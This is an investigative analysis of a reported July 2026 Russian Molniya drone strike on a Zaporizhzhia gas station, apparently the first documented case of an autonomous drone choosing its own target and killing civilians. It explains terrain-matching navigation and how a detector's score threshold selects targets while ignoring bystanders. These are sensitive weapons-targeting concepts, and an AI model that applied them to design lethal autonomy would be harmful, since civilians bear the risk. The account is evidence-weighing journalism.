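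Markings on the missile's module give a production date of March 2025, The Insider reported. That is about three years after Nvidia stopped selling to Russia, so the module cannot have come from stock from before the halt. Nobody has published markings from the Molniya modules. A serial number might let Nvidia identify the first buyer, even if later buyers could not be traced.

Customs records show the size of the wider trade in Nvidia products. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) cites a 2024 Reuters report that about $17.6 million in Nvidia goods, including an older Jetson model, entered Russia through Hong Kong firms in the last five months of 2023. On 5 December 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle put the total since the invasion at more than $108 million, according to UNITED24 Media. Both figures cover all Nvidia products, so little about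 the Molniya can be inferred from them. At $300 apiece, a thousand modules would cost $300,000, a small fraction of either figure.

Ukraine has responded mainly by naming suppliers. On 7 December its military intelligence published a list of 20 Russian companies that help make Molniyas and identified 80 key employees of the main manufacturer, Atlant-Aero of Taganrog. The agency said the electronics in the various versions are largely standard and mostly Chinese. Neither Nvidia nor the US government appears to have announced any action against a seller of the computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones.

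### What outsiders would need to see

Ukraine keeps a public database of foreign parts from Russian weapons, where one would expect to find the Molniya's computer. Jackson, an American lawyer, searched it after an update on 13 November and found nine Nvidia records for the V2U, the Shahed, the Lancet and several other weapons, but none for the Molniya. The intelligence agency's December list of six Molniya versions, reproduced in Militarnyi's *Russia Already Has Six Versions of the Molniya Drones* (2026), doesn't include a separate autonomous model either.

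These gaps matter less than they seem to. The December list sorts the drones by airframe and task, so a Molniya-2 with an added computer could still be listed as a Molniya-2. The database may be incomplete, or another branch of the Ukrainian state may hold the debris. Still, the database had no entry for the most discussed Jetson of the war almost three months after the Times report.

According to Jackson, the fact-checking site Snopes found no credible evidence in its 25 November review that the reporting was false, but it too withheld a verdict because it lacked primary evidence, by which it meant confirmation from Russian forces. Russia has not acknowledged the incident, Gizmodo reported, and is unlikely to confirm it. Ukraine could settle much of the question without Russia's help.

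Ukraine has some reason to be discreet. When Beskrestnov first warned of the new drones, he said the military would look for countermeasures quietly, according to Levytska. Publishing a full analysis might reveal what Ukraine has learned about fooling the detector. But the Russian developers already have their own terrain images and target list, so releasing these would tell the developers little except that Ukraine has them too.

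The following records would let an outside expert check the main claims:

- Photographs of the debris where it fell at the gas station, with a log of everyone who handled the computer afterwards. These would connect the module to the fatal drone.
- A complete list of the recovered parts, stating whether investigators found a cable spool, an optical converter, a mobile modem or a satellite receiver.
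- The terrain images, which should lead to this gas station if the module came from this drone.
- The detector, its list of categories, and the part of the program that passes its results to the steering. An expert could run them on pictures of other gas stations.
- Radio recordings and tracks of the group of six, with times that match the explosion.
- Any log the computer wrote during the flight. Even a few seconds of it could show whether the software had marked a propane tank before the drone hit the wall.

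## The flight, step by step

Nobody has published a flight log or a video of the drone's approach, so the sequence is based on what Ukrainian air defence officials observed, what investigators say they found in the debris, and the damage on the ground. In the table, "recorded" means someone reported observing the step or its effects, and "inferred" means people worked it out from other evidence.

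| Step | What reportedly happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | People loaded terrain images and software trained to find certain targets | Found in wreckage |
| Programming | Operators set a course to one gas station | Inferred, probably from the terrain images |
| Launch | No account gives the place, the time or the crew | Unknown |
| Flight | About six drones flew together without transmitting | Recorded |
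| Navigation | The drone held its course by terrain matching | Inferred |
| Search and choice | The software picked out a target, most likely propane tanks | Inferred |
| Dive | The drone came down towards that target | Inferred |
| Collision | The drone hit a wall before it reached the station | Recorded, but without a published photograph |
| Explosion | Shrapnel killed three people | Recorded |

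The search, the choice and the dive are what make this attack unusual, and they have the least direct evidence.

### Preparation

Tom's Hardware reports that the Molniya tests began in May, after months of trials with self-targeting drones. By July the developers had already trained the detector to recognise propane tanks, so the crew only had to give the drone a destination and pictures of the ground along the way.

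They may also have programmed it to look for certain targets. In September, the Russian news site Lenta.ru quoted Beskrestnov as saying that Russian forces load these drones with the parameters of the buildings and vehicles they want to hit. If crews do this before each flight, someone may have picked propane tanks specifically for this attack. If every drone carries the same standard list, the crew picked only the gas station. The public accounts do not show which happened.

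### Where the drone could have come from

UNITED24 Media reported that crews without a catapult can launch a Molniya from an elevated position. According to preliminary Ukrainian assessments reported by Euromaidan Press, Russia's 50th Varyag Unmanned Systems Brigade is the main operator of the AI version, working alongside Rubicon. Those assessments concern general use of the drone and do not identify the crew of 6 July.

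The drone's speed and range roughly limit where it could have been launched. Public descriptions do not appear to include a cruising speed, so the best available figure is the top speed of 80 km/h given by Forces News, which also gives a maximum flight time of 40 minutes. Together these imply a range of about 53 km (80 × 40/60), within the 50 to 60 km that Beskrestnov gave NV the day after the strike. The declared range is only 40 km, the same as the maximum for Ukraine's own copy of the Molniya, according to UNITED24 Media.

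For a gas station at the southern edge of the city, about 20 km from the front line, the shortest possible flight would take 15 minutes. The longest flights depend on which range is right:

| Range | Farthest launch point behind the front line | Flight time at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km (declared) | 40 − 20 = 20 km | 30 minutes |
| 53 km (top speed × flight time) | 53 − 20 = 33 km | 40 minutes |
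| 60 km (Beskrestnov's upper figure) | 60 − 20 = 40 km | 45 minutes |

The crew was therefore probably on the Russian side within 40 km of the front line, and the drone was in the air for 15 to 45 minutes. Since it had exploded by 15:44, the latest plausible launch time is about 15:29.

These limits are loose. If the station was farther north, the crew must have been closer to the front by the same distance. A drone cruising at 60 km/h would need a third more time for each flight, and a winding route would also take longer. Some claimed ranges would allow a launch from much farther back. CSIS gives the Molniya-2 a range of up to 80 km, and Lenta.ru mentions a July claim that a Molniya flew 120 km and destroyed its target. At 80 km/h that flight would take an hour and a half, more than twice the flight time Forces News gives, so either the aircraft was unusual or the claim was exaggerated.

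### Staying on course without satellites

A drone that cannot measure its position soon gets lost. If a steady crosswind pushes it sideways at 3 metres per second, it will be 2.7 km off course after 15 minutes unless something corrects the drift. Drones normally use satellite navigation for this, but the AI Molniyas reportedly don't have it.

Terrain matching can take its place. Before the flight, someone loads pictures of the ground along the route, each tied to a position on the map. During the flight, the computer compares the camera's view with these pictures and looks for arrangements that stay the same from day to day, such as a road junction beside a railway line. A match gives the drone's position, so the computer can steer it back towards the route. Between matches, the computer estimates the position from the drone's speed and direction, and the error grows until the next match.

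*New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control* (Khomenko, 2025) describes a similar combination on an earlier Russian drone, which carried a large store of images and tracked its own movements between landmarks. That drone could also fall back on satellite navigation and mobile modems. A Molniya with only a camera and a computer has to rely on its camera.

The method works badly in fog, in darkness and over fields that look alike, but these limits would have mattered little on a July day over a large city on a wide river. The drone came down beside a gas station after flying at least 20 km. If that station was its destination, it probably got there because the navigation worked rather than by luck.

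### The group of six

Russia launched the drones at Zaporizhzhia in large waves, according to Meduza. Public accounts do not say whether all six drones in the silent group were heading for the same station, or what happened to the other five.

A silent group could simply be six drones that a crew loaded with the same route and launched one after another. Unlike a coordinated swarm, they would fly in a loose column without exchanging any information. If they were launched a minute apart and flew at 80 km/h, each would be about 1.3 km behind the one ahead.

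The Molniyas could have followed another aircraft by camera. CSIS reports that V2U drones have coordinated in groups by using visual markings, which would allow this, but there is no published sign that the Molniyas did it. Lenta.ru cites a July post in which Beskrestnov wrote that Russia had begun using long-range Gerbera drones to control Molniyas. Such control would normally need a radio link, and the officials detected none.

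Six drones may have been a large number for this part of the front, but the reported figures for Molniya use are hard to reconcile. Euromaidan Press wrote in July that Russia launched up to 10 Molniyas a day in the Zaporizhzhia direction. Beskrestnov told NV that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 a month on all fronts, which suggests far heavier use.

### From a camera image to a target

Once terrain matching had brought the drone near the station, the drone needed its object detector to aim at a particular object. Stored images could show where the station was, but not a car that had parked there that afternoon, and they may not have shown the tanks clearly.

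Developers train a detector on many pictures in which the objects of interest are already boxed and labeled. The program predicts where the objects are, compares its predictions with the correct answers, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. After many repetitions, it can mark similar objects in new pictures. Kramer gives "river", "military truck" and "person" as examples of categories such a system can learn.

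Some of the pictures can be artificial. Developers build a scene on a computer, place a tank in it, and produce images from many heights and angles and in different light. The tank's position in each image is already known, so nobody has to draw the boxes by hand. This is probably what Kushnikov, the Kharkiv aviation expert, meant by "trained in virtual reality", although he could also have meant that the developers rehearsed whole flights in a simulator. Artificial pictures are often too tidy. A real tank may be rusty or half hidden behind a parked van, and a detector that does well in the simulation can miss it.

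During the flight, the detector turns each camera image into a list of candidates. Each candidate has a position in the image, a category and a score, usually between 0 and 1, that reflects how closely that part of the image resembles the training examples. The score does not measure whether the object is military or whether anyone is standing beside it. A separate rule then determines what is done with the list.

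### An invented example

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A drone approaches a gas station with a detector that knows one category, "propane tank". The developers have told it to steer towards the candidate with the highest score, provided that the score is at least 0.60. Three objects are in view:

| Object | Score as "propane tank" | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| A white propane tank | 0.86 | Steers towards it |
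| A white delivery van | 0.34 | Ignores it |
| A woman standing two metres from the tank | 0.01 | Ignores her |

The software chooses a target by comparing three scores and taking the largest. The woman's score of 0.01 means only that she does not look like a tank; the software does not weigh her life against the tank's value. The drone would still steer at the tank if she walked away or if ten more people came to stand beside her. Most detectors would drop such a low score from the list, so the later steps of the program would have no record that anyone was there.

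Adding a category for people would not necessarily protect her. If the detector also marked her as a "person" with a score of 0.93, but the steering rule still used only tank detections, the drone would steer the same way. The developers would also have to write a rule that uses the "person" detection, for example one that makes the drone turn away when people are close to the target. Even then, a person seen from a fast-moving drone may take up only a few pixels in the image, and the detector could miss her.

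If a building hides the tank, the van has the highest remaining score, but that score, 0.34, is below the cut-off of 0.60, so the drone keeps searching. If the developers had set the cut-off at 0.30, the drone would dive at the van. They choose the cut-off long before the flight, without seeing the gas station on the day.

It is not publicly known whether the detector on the fatal drone had a category for people, or whether the drone had any rule for avoiding them. The example shows only that a detector can find tanks without either.

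### Why "most likely propane tanks"

According to Kramer's sources, the drone chose its exact target, "most likely propane tanks", based on its training to recognise and strike them. The sources therefore inferred the probable target from what the software could recognise. They would not have needed to say "most likely" if they had found a log entry recording a tank, a time and a score.

The inference is reasonable because officials say the code listed propane tanks among the targets, and the drone came down near a place that has them. Local air defence officials also told Kramer that Russia had been aiming autonomous drones at military recruitment centres and at gas station equipment such as pumps and propane tanks.

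That last statement also mentions pumps, which limits the inference. If the detector was trained to recognize several kinds of object at a gas station, its training alone cannot show which of them it selected that afternoon. The tanks may have been the example that officials found most striking. The case for tanks would be stronger if they were the only category on the list that matched anything at the station, and stronger still if they stood directly beyond the damaged wall on the drone's line of flight. Investigators who have visited the site could check the tanks' position with a map.

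Gizmodo later dropped the caution and stated as fact that the drone was "initially targeting propane tanks". dev.ua kept the word "likely", and The Insider did not say that the drone had picked a tank.

### The dive and the wall

The drone "swooped down from the sky", in Kramer's words, and crashed into a wall as it tried to navigate towards the gas station. Its height, speed and angle are unknown. Tom's Hardware writes that it failed to clear an apartment building, which suggests it was too low, while The Insider writes that it failed to manoeuvre around a building, which suggests it was too far to one side. Both outlets were summarising Kramer, so their accounts may differ only in wording.

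A drone can recognise a tank and still fly into a wall, because recognising a target does not require detecting the obstacles in between. To avoid the wall, the computer would have to estimate where solid objects are and how far away, then plan a path past them. Terrain images would not help much, because an apartment block photographed from above looks as flat as a car park. At 80 km/h the drone covers 22 metres a second, so it would have just over two seconds to avoid a wall 50 metres ahead, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop or hover.

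This does not fully explain the crash, though. If the camera could see the tank, there was nothing solid on the straight line between them, and a drone that kept exactly to that line would have got through. Something else must have happened, and there are several possibilities:

- The drone saw the tank past the edge of the building and hit the building while turning. Aircraft turn in an arc, and their wings need more room than a camera's line of sight.
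- It saw the tank over the roof, but wind or a loss of height carried it into the building.
- It mistook something on or near the wall for a tank and hit what it was aiming at.
- It had not found a target yet. It was still flying low along its programmed course, and the building was in the way.

The last possibility matters most, because then the software would not have chosen anything before the three people died. A drone built to choose targets would still have been flying without a pilot, but the deaths would have resulted from a navigation failure on a route that people had set. Euromaidan Press has reported that Molniyas generally fly low, so an apartment block could easily have stood in the drone's path and hidden the station from its camera.

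Kramer's sources say that the choice came before the crash, once the drone was close to the station. They may have unpublished evidence for this, such as a sharp change of course just before the crash, but the known evidence does not rule out a crash during the search. The height and direction of the marks on the wall could help show which happened, since a drone that had already turned towards the tanks would probably have struck at a different angle from one still following its route.

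### Are such drones more precise than pilots?

Kramer also writes that self-targeting drones hunt for objects "with greater precision than a human pilot can provide", and that they can be more accurate than a munition sent to preset coordinates. The second claim is easy to accept, because if a tank's map position is off by ten metres, a munition sent there will miss, but a drone with a camera can correct the error.

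It is harder to judge whether software is more precise than a pilot, because precision can mean finding the right object or reaching it. Software may be better at holding a small target steady in the image, and jamming cannot cut it off from the camera. But the drone of 6 July did not reach its target. A pilot flying an ordinary Molniya sees much the same picture from the nose camera, but knows without special training that the drone cannot fly through a building.

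A pilot had probably already hit a small target of this kind in Zaporizhzhia. In April 2025, an FPV drone struck the gas module of a gas station there and started a fire of about 20 square metres, according to Militarnyi's *Enemy FPV Drone Attacks Civilian Facility in Zaporizhzhia* (2025). The report does not describe the drone's guidance, but pilots normally flew FPV drones at that time.

People can also choose the target and then let software steer the drone to it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, includes an account of a Ukrainian crew attacking a building with a Bumblebee drone. The two men compared the camera image with a digital map, agreed that they had the right building, and handed control to the software. The drone lost its signal on the way down but still hit an outside wall, while a second drone filmed the result. The software had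 an easier task than the Molniya's because the crew had already found the target and the wall was part of it.

None of these cases gives a success rate. Human pilots also crash drones into walls, and they may hit nothing at all if jamming cuts their video. A fair comparison would count how many drones of each type took off, reached the area and hit the intended object under similar jamming. Russia may have such figures from its tests. Ukrainian officials have said only that some of the AI-guided drones exploded on impact and others did not, which is more about whether the explosives worked than whether the drones hit their targets.

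Better aim would not necessarily have made the attack safer for bystanders. In the invented example above, a direct hit on the tank would have been a disaster for the woman beside it. A pilot could at least have seen people near the station and turned away, although piloted drones were killing civilians in the city during the same weeks.

### The explosion

The drone exploded on hitting the wall and threw out what Kramer calls a hail of shrapnel. He writes that Tetiana Bubynets ran for her life, and Tom's Hardware reports that the drone exploded near people sheltering below. Some of those present therefore seem to have known they were in danger. They may have heard the motor, or taken cover because of the warnings and earlier explosions in the city.

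They cannot have had much time. Many people near the front carry small detectors that react to a drone's radio signals, but this drone sent none. Three days earlier, Beskrestnov had written in the post that Levytska reported, "A UAV detector no longer saves you." Euromaidan Press reported that he also said the AI Molniya's small radar and heat signatures can delay detection until the drone is almost above its target.

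No public account gives the size or type of the warhead. A Molniya-2 usually carries a load of 3 to 5 kg, which could kill people in the open and damage cars some distance away. That fits the damage rescuers reported. The same-day reports do not mention a burning gas tank, which fits an explosion short of the tanks.

It is uncertain whether the crash made the attack deadlier. The drone exploded at the wall, close to people who had taken cover, and some of them might have survived if it had flown on. But it could then have hit the tanks and set the gas alight near cars and people.

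## Other autonomous drones, and whether this was the first to kill civilians

Ukrainian officials say Russia began testing Molniyas that select their own targets about two months before the gas station strike, also over Zaporizhzhia. Their account of 6 July is easier to believe because drones of this kind had appeared before the strike and appeared again within days of it. But the earlier tests also make it harder to be sure that this was the first such drone to kill a civilian, since a previous one could have done so without anyone noticing that it had no pilot.

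### The tests over Zaporizhzhia

Ukraine says the tests began in May, according to Meduza, and had found debris from such drones before 6 July. On 7 July, four days after his first warning, Beskrestnov told NV's radio station that Russian forces were using AI Molniyas against Zaporizhzhia and the Dnipro Hydroelectric Station, the city's dam and power plant. He did not mention the gas station in the remarks that NV published. He may not have known what had hit it, or he may have kept quiet while investigators worked.

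Around 9 July, Ivan Fedorov announced that Ukrainian crews had shot down an AI Molniya. According to Euromaidan Press, Zaporizhzhia police, the National Guard and interceptor crews used two interceptor models made by the Ukrainian company General Cherry. The same two models accounted for 43% of the Molniyas Ukraine shot down in March 2026. Shooting down an autonomous Molniya therefore does not seem to require a special weapon, as long as someone spots it in time.

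General Cherry released a video of the interception. The company has a commercial reason to advertise the interception, since it has reached the final stage of a Pentagon drone programme and plans to make interceptors in New Hampshire. The video can show an interceptor hitting a Molniya, but not that the Molniya had no pilot. The public evidence for that is Beskrestnov's description of the drone. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) illustrated the deaths of 6 July with a still from the video, although the still shows a different drone.

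Ukrainians named the 50th Varyag brigade and Rubicon as the likely operators, which is also consistent with the strike being a test. Euromaidan Press describes both as among the formations that Russia uses to try out its newest drone technology on this part of the front.

It is fairly certain, then, that autonomous Molniyas were attacking the city around the time of the strike. How strongly this suggests that the drone that hit the gas station was autonomous depends on what share of the city's Molniyas were, and neither army has published a figure. If, hypothetically, one in ten was autonomous, this one was probably flown by a pilot, and the radio silence and the computer files would have to be strong evidence to show otherwise. If half were autonomous, much weaker physical evidence would be enough.

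The reports are also not fully independent, because Beskrestnov was the source for the report of the drone that hit a Ukrainian facility, for both July warnings and for the description of the drone that crews shot down. If he misread one of these, he could have misread the others in the same way. But Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, also spoke of the drones in the plural, and The Daily Wire quoted him as saying, "Machines are making decisions to strike." The two unexploded drones that reporters saw in August also had the kind of equipment Beskrestnov had described in July.

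### Strikes on gas stations in the city

The table lists strikes on gas stations in Zaporizhzhia in the summer of 2026 for which a date and some casualty information are available.

| Date | Reported damage | Reported casualties |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June | A gas station | Civilians wounded, number not given |
| 23 June | A station's building, canopy and metal supports | One woman, 23, injured |
| 24 June | A gas station and a place to eat | One person killed; three children among the wounded |
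| 6 July, morning | Several gas stations | Three people injured |
| 6 July, afternoon | The station where the three people died | Three killed; nine injured when the death toll stood at two |

The table's entry for 21 June is the most weakly sourced, because it comes from The Monexus' *When the war reaches a gas station* (2026), an opinion article based on a one-line alert from a Ukrainian broadcaster. The next day's strike is better documented. UNN's *Russians attacked a gas station and a parking lot in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) quotes Ivan Fedorov on the damage and the injured woman. For 24 June, UNN reported one death from attacks on the city and the surrounding district, but the death may not have happened at the gas station.

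The list is incomplete, especially after 6 July, so weeks without an entry do not mean that the attacks stopped. Clément Molin, a French open-source researcher, had mapped 15 stations hit in Zaporizhzhia region over several months, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* (2026). The attacks also began before June. OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute, reported strikes on logistics sites, including petrol stations, in Dnipro and Zaporizhzhia on 30 April and on 3, 4 and 5 May. The strikes killed two people and injured 37 across the two cities.

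Nobody has said publicly what guided the drones of 21, 23 and 24 June. They came when Ukraine says Russia was testing autonomous Molniyas, but piloted FPV drones also began hitting the centre regularly in those weeks.

### Why the target does not reveal the pilot

Russian forces were attacking gas stations all over Ukraine that summer, often with drones that nobody has described as autonomous. On 3 July a Geran, the Russian version of the Shahed, hit the roof of a station in Pyriatyn, hundreds of kilometres from the fighting, and injured six people. The Kyiv Independent reported that the Geran weighed about 200 kilograms. In Kharkiv, an FPV drone injured a 22-year-old woman in the second attack on a gas station in one day, according to Radio Svoboda. A Molniya-type drone also hit a station in Kharkiv on 5 July, the day before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, the local news site Objectiv reported.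 How the Molniya-type drone was guided is unknown.

Molin had mapped 160 damaged stations across the country. The Center for Information Resilience, a nonprofit that investigates war crimes, recorded 66 attacks on gas stations in June, up from 15 in May. The real increase was probably smaller, because the May count seems too low. OSW reported that Russia damaged eleven stations in Kharkiv on 1 and 2 May, which would leave only four for the rest of the country and month. The nonprofit may have counted only attacks it could verify, or treated several hits in one wave as a single attack.

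A hit on a propane tank would be only weak evidence of who or what aimed the drone. Serhii Kuiun, who runs a fuel-market consultancy, told the Kyiv Independent that petrol stations keep their fuel underground, so repairs usually mean replacing pumps and other surface equipment. Liquefied gas, however, is often stored above ground in a visible tank. A pilot looking for a target would choose the same objects as a trained detector, and a pilot had probably already done so in Zaporizhzhia in April 2025.

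Station owners have responded by removing their gas tanks or enclosing them in concrete. The concrete is meant to stop fragments, but it might also prevent a detector trained on pictures of bare tanks from recognizing them, at least until the developers add pictures of enclosed tanks to the training data.

### Why gas stations and recruitment centres?

Zaporizhzhia's air defence officials have said Russia aimed its autonomous drones at gas station equipment and military recruitment centres. They have not explained why, and Russia has not acknowledged the tests.

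Viktor Kevliuk, a defence expert, told the Kyiv Independent that Russia's wider campaign against gas stations is mainly meant to disrupt civilian life and the supply of fuel to areas near the front. He added that Ukrainian troops also rely heavily on commercial stations. Kuiun sees a propaganda motive too, because Ukraine has been attacking Russia's oil industry and Moscow wants to show Russians that Ukrainians are also queuing for fuel. Russian media reported that Ukraine hit 19 gas stations in Russia's Belgorod region over five days in late July.

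Those explanations account for the choice of gas stations, but not for using them to test software. One plausible technical reason is that gas stations are easy targets, because they don't move, stand in the open beside roads, and look much alike. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer complained that drones with machine vision had trouble following moving targets and that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away. Developers with similar problems would have reason to start with a large, stationary target.

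A detector trained to recognise recruitment centres in general would probably confuse them with schools and clinics, because they often look like any other office building from the air. It would be simpler to give the drone the position or pictures of a particular centre, in which case people would have chosen the building. Russia may therefore have been testing two methods in the same city, so findings about a drone sent to a recruitment centre may not apply to one sent to a gas station.

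### From the V2U to the Molniya

The manufacturer's complaint appears in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published on 2 June 2025 by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group. ISW judged that neither army was using AI drones at scale and that promises of an immediate revolution were premature. It had good reasons, including footage published in January 2024 of a Russian Lancet that locked onto an armoured vehicle and then veered into a pile of debris at the last moment. Both armies had turned to fibre-optic cable instead of AI.

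The same article describes an exception, a group of six Russian drones that a Ukrainian specialist observed on 18 May 2025. Their wings were in different colours, which let the drones recognise one another. Each reportedly carried a Jetson computer and a 3-kilogram warhead, navigated by the appearance of the terrain, and selected a target without an operator approving the strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in groups of two to six.

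ISW did not name the drone, but it was probably the V2U. A week later, Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia was using the V2U in the Sumy region with a Jetson Orin on board, according to OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025). The coloured wings also match CSIS's description of the V2U.

By late 2025, the V2Us that CSIS studied no longer had mobile modems. In *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, a CSIS podcast about Bondar's April 2026 report, the hosts discuss her claim that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous system in combat. By early May, Ukrainian officials were blaming the V2U for a series of attacks on gas stations in one city.

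That city was Kharkiv, whose mayor, Ihor Terekhov, said on 4 May that Russian forces had carried out 15 strikes on 11 of its gas stations in a week, using V2Us programmed to attack them. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia deliberately strikes gas stations in Ukraine's Kharkiv, mayor says* (2026) also reports that he asked owners to put barriers around the gas dispensers, because virtually all the strikes had been aimed at those. Gwara Media (2026) quotes him as saying that the drones use AI to identify the stations, that some stations were attacked twice, and that some drones fell nearby without exploding.

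Prosecutors also made a preliminary finding that Russia had used V2Us in attacks on gas stations in Kharkiv and nearby Chuhuiv on 1 May, according to Ukrinform's *Strikes on gas stations in Kharkiv and Chuhuiv*. Hromadske reported that the attacks wounded one station employee and caused an acute stress reaction in another.

The Kharkiv attacks may be the best supporting evidence from outside Zaporizhzhia. Repeated hits on gas dispensers suggest that the dispensers were individually targeted, and if the drones carried no modem, no pilot was choosing them over the mobile phone network. Jamming makes it difficult to hit something that small from coordinates alone, even if planners had taken each dispenser's position from satellite pictures. A detector that recognises gas equipment explains the pattern well. It would also mean that Russia had such software two months before 6 July and only had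 to move it into a cheaper aircraft. Beskrestnov told NV that this is roughly what happened. He found that the system in the Molniya looked very similar to the V2U's, which Russia had been trying to perfect for several years.

The mayor gave no public evidence for what the drones were programmed to do. The unexploded drones he mentioned could have provided it, but investigators do not appear to have published what was found in them. The group of about six on 6 July was the same size as the largest test groups of 2025, though six is also a convenient number for an ordinary crew to launch.

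The move to the Molniya is probably the biggest change since ISW's article. The V2U is a specialised aircraft, while Russia already builds ordinary Molniyas in large numbers and can add a computer to them cheaply. ISW expected armies to begin with narrow tasks, such as attacking armoured vehicles or aircraft. Russia seems to have begun with a narrow task, but in cities and against gas stations.

Larger drones are also becoming more autonomous. In June 2026, OECD's *Russian Military Deploys AI-Enabled Shahed Drones for Autonomous Attacks in Ukraine* (2026) described a new "Geran Seeker" that recognises targets and can complete an attack after its operator loses control. In July, Beskrestnov said that full automation of Shaheds was still only a matter of time. Both may be right, because completing an attack without the operator may involve only last-mile guidance.

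It is less clear how common autonomous target selection has become. Beskrestnov spoke of AI Molniyas "en masse" and on all fronts. Meduza wrote in August that armies had so far used machine vision at scale only for the final stage of an attack, after a person had chosen the target. Both accounts can be right if many of the "AI" Molniyas elsewhere carry only a tracker.

### The wording of the claim

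Bondar called the attack of 6 July the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. This does not rule out earlier attacks in which such drones from Ukraine or another country killed people, Russian ones killed soldiers, or the deaths were never traced to an autonomous drone.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) kept all three limits. Semafor's broader version, that these were the first deaths of any kind Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, is hard to believe. If Russia was launching dozens of self-targeting drones a day at the front in 2025, at least one has probably killed a soldier, even if nobody has documented it.

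### Two deaths in Chuhuiv

The most serious challenge to Bondar's narrower claim is an earlier strike in Chuhuiv, a town near Kharkiv. At about 9:10 on 28 April 2026, ten weeks before the strike in Zaporizhzhia, a drone hit the ground near a residential area. It killed a 70-year-old man and wounded a 74-year-old man, who died in hospital. Prosecutors "preliminarily identified" the drone as a V2U and opened a war crimes case, according to Ukrinform's *Russian forces strike Chuhuiv this morning, resulting in two dead*.

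Gwara Media reported that prosecutors described the V2U as a drone that uses AI to find and attack targets autonomously. The town's mayor, Halyna Minaeva, said the two men had been walking along the road. She described the drone as small and "something new", and said it had left a shallow crater. The town's website published the prosecutors' statement under the title *Enemy UAV hits Chuguev*. These reports all take the identification from the prosecutors' office, so they count as one source for it.

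If the identification is right and the drone was choosing its own target, Russia had killed two civilians this way before 6 July. The deaths are not in doubt, but evidence about the guidance is missing, because prosecutors named only a type of drone, and only provisionally. The V2U can also be flown by a pilot, though some examples had no modem, which makes this less likely for one launched in 2026. No one outside the investigation knows what the drone was aiming at. It might have selected the two men, selected a parked car and missed, or crashed.

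The same doubts apply in part to the Zaporizhzhia strike. But officials there have described target code and a silent group of drones, and nothing comparable is public about the drone in Chuhuiv. A report on the Chuhuiv drone's debris could change which attack counts as the first.

An even earlier claim concerns the V2U. In September 2025, Ukrainian media reported Beskrestnov's warning about the drone and said that V2Us had already attacked groups of people, including at a market. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) collects these articles under an AI-generated summary. The entry lists death among the types of harm, but its article summaries mention only attacks and injuries. They give no name, date or number of victims, so they do not establish that anyone died.

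### Ukraine's own drones

The oldest claim from this war is about a 2024 test near Bakhmut, which New Scientist reported and Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that a team sent ten quadcopters towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that the drones killed two Russian soldiers.

If this is true, the test took place about two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike, and the drones had more freedom than a Molniya sent to a particular gas station. But the public evidence is a manufacturer's claim. Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine to relax its rules against fully autonomous targeting and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones, so he benefits if people think the technology works. Still, a company might hesitate to invent a test that its own country's rules appear to forbid.

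In September 2025, Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) reported another Ukrainian first, in which three drones coordinated the timing and manner of an attack on Russian forces without human direction. This kind of autonomy differs from selecting a target, because software can determine which drone drops its bomb, and when, after a person has chosen the target.

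Ukraine's tests in Crimea are closer to what Russia is said to have done in Zaporizhzhia. Mykhailo Fedorov, interviewed on 30 July after his dismissal as defence minister, said that Ukraine had carried out test strikes in Crimea with a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot (Kramer 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). He said that nobody was mass-producing it yet, and that it was among the technologies he might work on if he went into business.

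Fedorov did not say what the drones hit. Meduza wrote that no deaths from these attacks had been reported, but some may have gone unreported. A drone without a radio link cannot send back pictures of the result, and Russian officials in Crimea would have had no more reason to suspect that a drone had no pilot than Ivan Fedorov did on 6 July.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Long before these reports, a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya led to headlines about the first killing by an autonomous drone. The panel described fighting from the previous year, when forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that drones had hunted down these troops and their supply convoys, and it named the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. The panel called this drone a lethal autonomous weapon and said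 that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

The panel's wording doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The panel listed larger, remotely piloted drones in the same passage and did not attribute particular casualties to the quadcopters. It also described how the weapons were programmed, which is not evidence that they operated that way on a given day. STM's chief executive later said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. The targets were fighters and their convoys, and the panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had harmed civilians.

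### How the cases compare

| Case | Public evidence that software chose the target | Who was harmed | Are the deaths established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | The UN panel's description of the weapon, which its maker disputes | Fighters and supply convoys came under attack | No death traced to a Kargu-2 |
| Quadcopters near Bakhmut, 2024 | The manufacturer's account | Two Russian soldiers, by the same account | Not independently |
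| V2U at a market, reported in 2025 | General reports about the drone | Groups of civilians, reportedly | No |
| V2U in Chuhuiv, 28 April 2026 | A preliminary identification of the drone type | Two civilians | Yes |
| Ukrainian drones in Crimea, by July 2026 | The former minister's statement | Unknown | None reported |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | Target code, radio silence and similar debris, mostly as described by Ukrainian officials | Three civilians | Yes |

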